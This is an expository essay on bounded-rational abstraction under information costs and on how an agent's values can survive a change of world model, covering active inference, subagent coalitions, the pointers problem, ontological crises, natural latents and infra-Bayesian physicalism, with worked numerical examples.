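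## Choosing abstractions under limited processing capacity

In the gamble of the last section, merging the states with good and poor odds lowered the agent's average payoff by 1.5. If finding out which state she is in costs her 2, she does better to merge them. Coarse descriptions that meet the exact conditions for merging don't lower her expected payoff, but an agent with limited time and attention also has to know when to use one that does.

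Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, argue that abstraction results from a lack of capacity rather than from extra work spent sorting things into groups. An agent that can take in only a little information about its situation has to respond to many situations in the same way, and so treats them as one.

### A price for information

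Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, turn this idea into an objective. An agent sees a world state w and takes an action a with probability p(a|w). It chooses these probabilities to maximise

Σ p(w) p(a|w) U(w, a) − (1/β) I(W; A).

The first term is expected utility. In the second, I(W; A) is the mutual information between state and action,

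I(W; A) = Σ p(w) p(a|w) log [p(a|w) / p(a)],

where p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. Mutual information measures how much a person who learned the state would find out about the action. If the agent acts the same way in every state, it is zero. If there are two equally likely states and the agent always takes a different action in each, it is one bit, the information in a fair coin toss.

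The number 1/β is the utility deducted for each unit of information the agent processes. As β grows, the deduction approaches zero and the agent takes the best action in every state. As β falls to zero, the deduction grows without limit and the agent uses the best policy that is the same for all states.

The cost term comes from a simpler model in which the agent has a default policy and pays for departing from it in response to the state. Genewein and Braun ask which default gives the best results on average. It turns out to be the agent's own overall frequencies, p(a), and the average departure from them is the mutual information. The best policy is then

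p(a|w) = p(a) e^{βU(w, a)} / Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Each action starts from its overall frequency and gains weight exponentially with its utility in the present state. Since p(a) itself depends on the policy, one computes the two in turn until they stop changing.

### Two specialised actions and a general one

Suppose a doctor treats patients who each have one of two equally common infections. Each of two narrow drugs has a utility of 10 against the infection it targets and 0 against the other, and a broad drug has a utility of 6 against either.

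A doctor who must choose deterministically has 3² = 9 possible policies. Three of them prescribe the same drug to everyone and use no information, and the best of these, the broad drug, is worth 6. The other six use one bit, and the best of them, always giving the matching narrow drug, is worth 10 minus the penalty per bit. The doctor should therefore switch to the broad drug when that penalty is more than 4.

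The formula gives a different answer. With natural logarithms, the unit of information is the nat, and a bit is about 0.69 nats. If the penalty per bit is λ, then e^{βU} equals 2^{U/λ}. With a penalty of 4 per bit, the odds of the right narrow drug against the wrong one are 2^{10/4}, about 5.7 to 1, so the doctor gives the right one with probability 0.85 and never uses the broad drug. The treatment is worth 8.5 on average. The policy uses 0.39 bits, for a penalty of 1.56, which leaves 6.94, compared with 6 for either deterministic policy.

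| Price per bit | Net value of always matching | Best policy | Bits used | Net value of best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Right narrow drug 99.9% of the time | 0.99 | 9.00 |
| 4 | 6 | Right narrow drug 85% of the time | 0.39 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 2 | Right narrow drug 70% of the time | 0.12 | 6.05 |
| 9 | 1 | Broad drug for everyone | 0 | 6 |

The two answers differ because raising accuracy from 85 to 100 per cent adds 1.5 to the average benefit but takes another 0.61 bits, which carry a penalty of 2.44. A deterministic policy must use either the whole bit or none of it.

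The broad drug takes over where

1 + 2^{10/λ} = 2 · 2^{6/λ},

which happens at a price of about 8.43. The change is sudden. Just below that price the doctor still gives the right narrow drug 69 per cent of the time, and just above it she ignores the infection altogether. Narrow drugs given blindly are worth only 5, so a very small amount of information isn't enough to make them competitive. Genewein and Braun found the same kind of jump in an example with payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.7, at a price equivalent to about 0.38 per bit. Deterministic policies would have switched at 0.3.

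A doctor who already knew the infection would have no reason to give the wrong drug 15 per cent of the time. The randomness makes sense only as the result of less processing, such as a quick test that is right 85 per cent of the time. Genewein and colleagues describe another process with the same result, in which the agent considers actions at random, according to their overall frequencies, until it accepts one. If the doctor always accepts the right narrow drug and accepts the wrong one with probability 0.18, she chooses the right one 85 per cent of the time and considers 1.7 drugs on average, compared with two for perfect accuracy.

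### Which situations get merged

In a larger example from Genewein and colleagues, a shop sees what a customer has bought and recommends something else. If the customer bought a laptop, recommending a laptop sleeve is worth 3, recommending the best-selling item in the computer category is worth 2.2, and recommending the best-selling item among all electrical goods is worth 1.6. There are thirteen possible purchases in four categories, which form two larger groups. If all purchases are equally likely, the three levels of recommendation compare as follows.

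| Recommendation depends on | Payoff | Bits | Net at 0.30 per bit | Net at 0.55 | Net at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item bought | 3 | 3.70 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Its category | 2.2 | 1.99 | 1.60 | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Its larger group | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.90 |

As information becomes harder to process, the best of the three levels of abstraction shifts from the item to the category and then to the larger group. The groups are useful here because the same response works well for all their members.

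Merging tasks can be worthwhile even when the penalty for processing information is close to zero. In another example, Genewein and Braun's agent colours cells on a 3×3 grid. One task rewards each coloured cell but requires an empty row and an empty column, so nine patterns tie for the best score, each with four coloured cells. A second task accepts any of the 126 patterns with four coloured cells. For this task, the agent uses only the nine patterns that also suit the first, so it doesn't have to tell the two tasks apart. In a third task, the score is the number of coloured cells as long as that number is even, so the best patterns have eight. When the penalty is large, the agent uses the four-cell patterns there too and scores 4 instead of 8.

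Adding irrelevant detail to the states does not change the best policy under this objective. For example, recording whether each patient owns a rug doubles the number of states but leaves the payoffs the same. In the simpler model with a fixed default, however, irrelevant distinctions between actions can change the policy. If the default is to choose uniformly from a list, listing the broad drug twice under two brand names makes the doctor more likely to prescribe it.

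However, mutual information is a strange measure of effort. An action that depends on whether a thousand-digit number is prime uses at most one bit, no matter how long it takes to find out. Computing the best policy can also be harder than taking the best action, because the standard method evaluates every action in every state, as Genewein and Braun acknowledge. The theory describes how an agent with limited capacity would behave if long practice or natural selection, for instance, had already tuned its responses.

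The formula also rules out very few policies if an observer can choose the utilities. Any policy p(a|w) that gives every action positive probability in every state maximises the objective when U(w, a) = (1/β) log [p(a|w) / p(a)], so Shah's construction has a counterpart here.

### How people simplify a maze

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) tests whether people make such trade-offs. Participants planned routes around obstacles in two-dimensional mazes. In the paper's model, value-guided construal, a person plans with a simplified maze that contains only some of the obstacles. The value of a simplified maze is the utility of the plan it leads to, minus a penalty that grows with the number of obstacles included.

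Suppose keeping each obstacle in mind lowers utility by 1, and overlooking one of them would lead to a detour that lowers it by 5. The person should include that obstacle in the simplified maze, even if it is far from the route they eventually take, and leave out any obstacle that would not affect the plan, even one beside the route.

After each maze, the researchers tested how accurately participants remembered the obstacles and asked how confident they were and how aware they had been of each one. They also tracked participants' mouse movements during planning, according to TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify and solve problems*. All these measures supported the model.

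The preprint, *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), gives more detail about one experiment, which used mazes designed to separate an obstacle's importance from its distance to the best route. The researchers compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten other predictors of memory, based on methods of searching for a route and on features such as an obstacle's appearance. Removing value-guided construal from the statistical analysis worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

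People might remember an obstacle simply because it is conspicuous or because they walked past it. To control for this, the researchers had 88 new participants view patterns identical to the mazes without planning, and another 80 follow a trail along a route that an earlier participant had taken. After the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, the model's predictions still helped explain the planners' accuracy (χ² = 106.36, p = 6.2 × 10⁻²⁵) and confidence (χ² = 18.56, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵).

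People also depart from the model in systematic ways. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data and found that participants who noticed one obstacle tended to notice its neighbours, whether or not these mattered. Awareness of a given obstacle rose with awareness of the two nearest obstacles (coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29) and fell with awareness of the two furthest (−0.13 each). The model does not predict this pattern, which also appeared in a new eye-tracking experiment. Participants also came closer to the ideal simplification when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze, where a single area of attention could cover them.

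One explanation is that people can't do enough computation to find the ideal simplification. The full model requires evaluating every combination of obstacles, so a maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 simplified versions, each with its own plan. Working through all of them would take more effort than planning once with the whole maze. Spatial attention may be a way to select a reasonable set of obstacles with little effort.

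The experiments are good evidence that people leave out details according to what a plan requires. They give less support to the formula of Genewein and colleagues, because Ho's model penalizes the number of obstacles a person keeps in mind, not the number of bits. The experiments also don't show that people ought to plan this way. Participants who kept every obstacle in mind could still find a route, and whether they wasted effort depends on how burdensome the effort was for them.

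### Goals as predictions

All these models assume that the agent already has a utility function. In 2025 Richard Ngo sketched a more ambitious theory, which he admitted was half-formed. He wanted a single account of how agents understand the world and how they influence it, and he thought expected utility theory was a poor basis for one. It treats beliefs and goals as separate, whereas real agents express both in the same concepts and acquire those concepts as they learn, so their goals change when their concepts do. Agents also often act on habits learned by trial and error, long before they have any belief about why the habits work.

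Ngo found a better starting point in active inference, a theory from neuroscience. It builds on the idea that the brain is a hierarchy of predictions. The lowest level predicts what the senses will register, and each higher level predicts the one below in more abstract terms, from edges and shapes up to dogs and animals. When a prediction and an observation conflict, the agent can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. For example, someone who predicts that they will be warm will put on a coat if that prediction is hard enough to revise. Ngo uses the word "goals" for predictions that are this hard to revise.

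*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) notes a formal link to the theory of information costs through a shared quantity called free energy. If U is the logarithm of a likelihood and β is 1, the formula for the best policy becomes Bayes's rule for updating beliefs, so the same equation can describe an agent that acts and one that infers.

According to Ngo, active inference includes expected utility theory as a special case, in which an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's goal. He sets aside the value of information, and this matters. Suppose an agent's goal gives probability 0.8 to a warm room and 0.2 to a cool one. Heating the room for certain scores log 0.8 = −0.22. Leaving it to a device that makes the room warm with probability 0.8 scores

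0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50,

so an expected utility maximiser heats the room. But active inference also rewards expected information, a combination that *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents as one of its strengths. Finding out what the device did is worth 0.50, which brings its total to 0 and makes it the better option. The agent then matches the frequencies in its goal when it could have had a warm room every time.

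Persistence despite contrary evidence also seems too weak a test for a goal. A nervous passenger may still expect the ferry to sink after a hundred safe crossings, without wanting it to. An agent's readiness to pursue a goal distinguishes it from such an expectation, and that readiness is much of what the theory was supposed to explain.

### Coalitions of subagents

Ngo thought active inference lacked an account of competing goals. He proposed thinking of an agent as a coalition of subagents, each a fairly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals that may itself consist of smaller subagents. He hoped one theory would then apply at every scale, from parts of a person to companies and countries.

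His main argument concerns how subagents should combine. A theorem by John Harsanyi implies that, under plausible conditions, a group of expected utility maximisers should merge into one whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets it. It can't strictly prefer a fair coin toss both to giving Alice the cake and to giving it to Bob without violating Independence, unless losing a fair toss counts as a different outcome from being passed over.

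Alice and Bob also have a reason to lie about how much they like cake. Ngo therefore wanted coalitions to agree on procedures that work even if everybody is self-interested, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose. For larger agents, he suggested markets to combine the subagents' predictions, auctions to decide whose plan to carry out, and votes to settle values.

Ngo favoured deciding votes by drawing one ballot at random, because this encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents with equal votes are choosing between the drugs from the earlier example. Each values a different narrow drug at 10, the other narrow drug at 0 and the broad drug at 6. If each votes for its favourite, each has an expected value of 5, but if both vote for the broad drug, each gets 6. He acknowledged one drawback: subagents may begin with extreme demands to win concessions for dropping them.

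Several readers thought Ngo had given up on expected utility too soon. One pointed out that the indifferent merged agent could give each cake to whoever was easier to supply, so Alice and Bob could both expect more cake than under an even split. If each extra slice mattered less than the one before, adding their utilities would already favour sharing. Another reader argued that any merger that captures all mutual gains must maximise some weighted sum of utilities. Ngo replied that such mergers may be unattainable. In a marriage, the most consistent arrangement might be for one partner to make every decision with the other's interests in mind, but few people would trust a spouse with that much power.

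In a longer reply, a critic questioned whether agents need subagents. A simple chess program has no competing parts and just searches for moves using a fixed rule for scoring positions. Where subagents exist, strong selection may reduce them to components, like the specialised organisms that make up a Portuguese man o' war. Ngo answered that the two views are the same for an agent that can calculate everything. For less capable agents, he thought it was useful for one part to be able to object to a clever plan just because similar plans tend to fail, even if it couldn't criticise the plan in the plan's own terms. The critic later became less confident that Bayesian theory was a complete account of intelligence, but remained unconvinced by coalitions.

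The chess program is a counterexample to the claim that every agent is a coalition. Ngo's weaker claim, that agents still forming their concepts benefit from several partial models, is more plausible. But it doesn't imply that these models must have their own goals or bargain with one another.

### Representing the world and valuing it

One house buyer accepts the name in the archive because tracing every past sale would cost too much. Another cares only about the record. Both treat a bought house and a stolen one alike, but if somebody offers to trace the sales for free, only the first will want to know the result. In the theory of Genewein and colleagues, the free offer corresponds to lowering the penalty on information processing towards zero. Distinctions that reappear were missing because of the penalty. Those that stay missing either don't matter to the agent or don't affect which action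 is best, as with the first two colouring tasks.

The theory therefore explains how an agent should represent the world, given what it values. It assumes a utility for every pair of state and action, including pairs the agent lacks the capacity to tell apart. In the maze experiments, the researchers likewise supplied the goal.

Ngo's proposal goes further, because an agent that learns a new concept can acquire a goal it couldn't have had before. The proposal describes how values might form and combine, but it gives no standard for judging the result. If a craving for alcohol has 60 per cent of the votes in a man's coalition, he will go to the bar on 60 per cent of evenings under a random ballot, and the procedure doesn't determine whether the craving should have had so many votes.

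## Values defined inside a world model that may be replaced

Ngo thought that agents acquire new goals along with new concepts. An agent who only thinks of a new possibility keeps her old concepts, but if she adopts a model that lacks them, her utility function may not apply to anything in that model.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth sets out the difficulty for an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The agent has a causal model whose variables are mostly latent. Its utility is a function of these variables and isn't defined outside the model, so the agent has to calculate expected utility within the model.

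Even so, the agent cares about the true values, not its estimates of them. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, and may never find out. Falsely convincing them that the friend is happy would not satisfy this hope. People can therefore care about whether something is true even if they will never have the evidence to settle it.

Suppose a second agent wants to help the first. If the helper uses the first agent's model, it may predict badly. If it uses a better model, that model may have no variable for happiness or for trees, and then the first agent's utility function has no input. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. A person who changes their mind about what the world contains faces the same problem, even without a helper.

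Asking people what they want doesn't avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person ranks that world low if the pictures include a news photograph of mass graves, but ranks it like any other if they don't show the genocide. The AI may then conclude that people want killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank actions instead of worlds fails when their model of the world doesn't include the action, as with genetic engineering a thousand years ago. A person's choices also don't show how much they value people they can't affect.

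Wentworth accepts that some concepts, such as a perpetual motion machine, probably don't correspond to anything, but others clearly do. The pattern we call a tree occurs in many places, and an alien with a very different world model could still notice that it can learn a lot about other trees by examining one.

### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth's main example of a missing counterpart is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The effect of no longer believing in ghosts depends on what else the person values for its own sake. Suppose their utility is h + g, where h measures their own honesty and g the happiness of ghosts. Once they stop believing in ghosts, they can drop g, and their ranking of everything else stays the same. But if they value honesty only because it pleases the ghosts, their utility is g alone, and without ghosts no action is better than any other.

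Demski extended the example to someone for whom the ghosts of ancestors are the reason to be honest, to work hard and not to murder relatives. If this person's beliefs already include how they would respond to learning that there are no ghosts, a helper could act on that response, and even this person need not face a crisis. The problem is hard when the person doesn't trust their own response. They would want to think carefully, perhaps with help, about what counts as good reasoning in a world without ghosts, so correctly predicting their first reaction wouldn't be enough to learn what they value.

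A reader added that people seldom act from a single motive. Someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense, and those reasons still apply after they discover that ghosts don't exist.

Demski's other example is depression, where the old concept is inaccurate but still refers to something real. People often treat depression as a single hidden condition that causes the symptoms, while many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose a helper understands all the links between these problems but has no variable for depression. It should neither settle for convincing people that their depression is cured nor fall back on their cruder model.

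Wentworth had suggested finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objected that there may be no good translation, and that a procedure that always supplies the best one available would hide this. He proposed instead that the helper use models that, by the person's own standards, track what the person cares about. People already believe that a good psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, even if her theory of it is unfamiliar. This approach works well when a person can assess the expert's methods and record. It is less useful for the believer in ghosts, whose own standards of assessment are in doubt.

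### Mapping a new model onto an old one

An agent that replaces its own model faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. The agent would avoid this problem if its utility depended only on its sensory inputs, which are the same in both theories. But de Blanc found this unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any signal inside the agent is only a proxy for those effects.

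His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, the present state and the agent's action give the probabilities of the next state, and each state gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe. A map φ assigns to every new state s a probability distribution over the old states o. The utility of a new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o).

The map φ runs from the new model to the old one because only the old states have utilities. To choose φ, de Blanc paired it with a second map in the other direction and used a computer program to search for the pair that gave the smallest total mismatch between the models. If we translate a state from either model into the other, let the agent act there, and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the first model predicts. The agent should also expect similar observations under both models.

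De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and then discovers that it has five. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table gives the best map his program found, with rounded figures. The last two columns apply the map to de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end and to a different goal of standing in the old cell 3.

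| New cell | Old counterpart | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The answer for de Blanc's goal is the one most people would give, but the other goal is less clear. In the old corridor, cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right end. These are different cells in the longer corridor, and the map gives full utility to the cell next to the right end. An agent that had wanted to be in the third cell from the left would disagree, but its old utility function was the same under either description, so no method that starts from that function can determine which was meant.

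The map can also be arbitrary when the new model draws fewer distinctions. Suppose the old model has two permanent states that look the same to the agent. In one a friend is happy, which is worth 10, and in the other the friend only seems happy, which is worth 0. The new model has a single state in their place. If φ gives probability p to "happy", the mismatch is proportional to

−log p − log(1 − p),

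which is smallest when p is 1/2. The new state is therefore worth 5, even if the agent used to be 90 per cent sure that the friend was happy. Had the old model distinguished two permanent forms of happiness, both worth 10, each of the three old states would get probability 1/3 and the new state would be worth about 6.7. A distinction that made no difference to the agent has changed its values.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and did not claim to have solved the problem. The method takes too much computation for large models. His program found several different maps that no small change would improve, and he reported the best from ten runs.

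### Mediation and redundancy

A different approach is to look for concepts that any adequate model would have to contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, without knowing which one Bob uses. The answer depends on two conditions:

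- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one of them from the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. Any small region of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region.

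The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

If Λ is redundant, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = Λ. Given Bob's latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Bob's variable therefore determines Λ. Conversely, Alice's guarantee must hold even if Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable, which he can do because X₂ is independent of X₁ once X₁ is known. So X₁ must determine Λ. By the same argument, X₂ must determine Λ, so Λ is redundant.

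The result also holds approximately. If X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ, and Bob's variable fails to mediate by at most δ bits, then Bob's variable leaves at most δ + 2ε bits of uncertainty about Λ.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. X₁ is the result of ten flips of the chosen coin, X₂ is the result of the next ten, and Alice's latent variable is the choice of coin. The two batches are independent given the coin, so mediation holds exactly. A single flip would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, but either batch of ten leaves only about 0.003 bits on average, so redundancy nearly holds.

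Bob may instead think about the flips in terms of the coin's shape and weight distribution. If his variables fully account for the connection between the two batches, they leave less than 0.006 bits of uncertainty about which coin Alice would say it is.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin that may have any bias, with all biases equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and a more careful calculation halves this bound.

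The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. Coins that land heads 60 and 90 per cent of the time will almost always give the same median, so even if Carol knows the median, seeing 900 heads in the first batch still helps her predict the second. The exact bias does mediate, but she can't determine it exactly from a finite batch. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* handles this by taking the bias only to reasonable precision, in an example where a die is rolled 1,000 times and then 1,000 times again.

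Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common feature and are independent given that feature. Even when one exists, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's model contains the information Alice needs. She still has to find out which function of his variables gives hers.

### Small disagreements and a failed proof

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions matters because agents with nearly the same predictions need not have nearly the same natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample using two strings, X₁ and X₂, of a million bits each. If X₂ is always a copy of X₁, the whole string is a natural latent. If the strings are independent, they share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant.

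Suppose Alice is nearly certain that the strings match, Bob is nearly certain that they are independent, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, their predictions differ by less than 50 bits, which is little for strings of this length, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a commenter doubted that agents who had learned from somewhat different data would disagree in this way. The doubt seems reasonable for Alice and Bob, because if the strings either always match or are independent, a single pair would show both of them who was right. The example is more worrying for agents who cannot make the decisive observation.

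Another difficulty was how often natural latents exist. Earlier work used a weaker, "stochastic" version of redundancy, in which once either X₁ or X₂ is known, the other adds nothing about Λ, though neither need determine Λ. A commenter gave the example of a bathroom's temperature, which affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether the occupant has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the occupant's skin, yet still not know the temperature. A suitable deterministic variable would be whether the room is above or below the temperature at which the mirror fogs, but only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

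In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that such a deterministic variable always exists, to a comparable degree of approximation. One step in the proof turned out to be invalid, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. The translation theorem doesn't depend on either proof, because it uses the stronger form of redundancy from the start. The proofs affect how many of the approximate regularities people find in data can serve as natural latents.

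Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. One critic argues that present AI systems are similar because they were trained on the same human photographs, text and code, and expects data gathered at other scales to lead to other concepts. The theorem is compatible with this criticism. It assumes that the agents can agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and a different division may have a different natural latent or none.

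### Utility over computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel keep the utility function but define it over the computations that the physical world carries out, whatever the world is made of. A computation here is a program with a particular input, such as the multiplication 7 × 9. The same utility function applies to two physical theories with no objects in common, as long as each theory implies which programs run.

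The theory needs a definition of when a program runs. It starts with a list of every conceivable combination of results for the programs of interest, including wrong ones such as 7 × 9 = 16. A history of the physical world is consistent with some of these combinations. A program has run if all the consistent combinations agree on its result. For example, a working calculator that displays 63 excludes every other answer to 7 × 9. If nothing in the world depended on the answer, every answer would be consistent with the world's history, and the multiplication would not have run.

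A procedure called the bridge transform turns the agent's beliefs about physics and about the results of programs into beliefs about which programs run. Suppose that a program outputs 0 or 1, and that a lamp then lights with probability 0.3 or 0.8 respectively. The two cases share a probability of 0.3 for a lit lamp and 0.2 for an unlit one. The chance that the program has not run is therefore at most 0.5. (The word "infra-Bayesian" refers to agents whose beliefs are a whole set of probability distributions. They choose the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best.)

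On this theory, an agent that wants diamonds would value simulations of the physics in which someone has defined "diamond". Kosoy and Appel considered a solution closer to de Blanc's, in which every physical theory comes with a map to one fixed vocabulary for stating values. They rejected it because the map makes absurd hypotheses too simple to state. If the vocabulary already includes paperclips, for example, it takes few extra words to say that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

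A serious drawback of the original theory is the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can, in effect, never lower the agent's utility. An agent can be sure that certain programs run, but it can never rule out that others do too, because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on them. Suppose running a happy life adds 5 to utility and running a miserable one subtracts 10. Whatever the agent does, its worst case includes the miserable life, so the 10 is subtracted from every option and doesn't affect the choice.

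For an agent that cares only about its own experience, death must then be the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. An agent with wider concerns must rank a world full of misery at least as high as an empty one. Kosoy and Appel admitted that human preferences seem to contradict this. They suggested, among other replies, that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the mathematics might need correcting, or that people should accept the consequences. Kosoy later called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

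In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaced the bridge transform with a version that keeps only the possibilities in which as few programs run as the agent's beliefs allow. An agent can then believe that a program isn't running and want it not to run. But the new version loses the old guarantee that more definite beliefs never add possibilities. For example, an agent with no idea how a sum is connected to the physical world is certain that nothing has computed it. If the agent's beliefs narrow to a single known answer, the theory implies that something has computed the sum. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning. The theory still has no account of how a physicalist agent learns.

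Defining values over computations doesn't fully remove the need for translation. If someone defined diamonds by a simulation of classical atoms and the world turns out to follow quantum laws, the world may never run that exact program. They would then have to decide which similar programs are close enough. For ghosts, the theory gives a definite answer, since a program for a ghost's feelings either runs or doesn't. But under the monotonicity principle, a world without ghosts can't be better than one where all the ghosts are miserable.

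### Whether the shared concept is the valued one

Concerns about temperature, trees or a friend's mood have a good chance of surviving a change of model, because many separate observations carry the same information about them. Facts that depend on rules, such as who rightfully owns a house, are harder to preserve. Suppose the archive and the neighbours always name the same owner, and this accepted owner is the rightful one 95 per cent of the time. The accepted owner is then an exact natural latent over the two reports, and any model that explains why they agree will contain it. But knowing the accepted owner still leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the rightful one. Someone who translated "owner" into its closest predictive equivalent would therefore end up valuing accepted ownership instead of rightful ownership.

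A faked smile raises the same difficulty. If a friend consistently hides their unhappiness, a model of their face and voice would pick out the cheerful manner that the two share. Adding observations of things the friend can't control, such as how they sleep, may bring the shared concept closer to happiness. More observations may not bring a concept closer to the title to a house. But an agent can still represent the title in a new model if that model describes past sales and forgeries, because the agent can then apply the rules of property to those descriptions.

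Prediction also can't settle what to do when one concept divides into two. In 1863 the mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covered two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. A collector who loves the stone's colour and hardness can go on valuing both. One who wants the material that Chinese carvers used for thousands of years should prefer nephrite. The chemistry is the same for both collectors, so their preferences must differ because they valued jade for different reasons, which neither may have needed to think about before.

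When nothing in the new model corresponds to the old concept, the agent can look first to her other preferences. If she had always thought it possible that there were no ghosts, she may already have had a view about whether honesty would be good in that case. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of "I am honest and there are no ghosts" would answer this question. If she had no such view, or doesn't trust the one she had, she can ask what else honesty did for her and for the people around her.

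Someone who stops believing in ghosts may find several acceptable replacements for a value that assumed they existed. If lying to a friend is wrong under all of them, she can act on that without choosing between them. Where they disagree, she can avoid irreversible steps until she has thought for longer. If they still disagree after that, her old utility function can't show that one replacement is correct, because it was defined on the assumption that ghosts exist. Choosing one then means adopting a new value.
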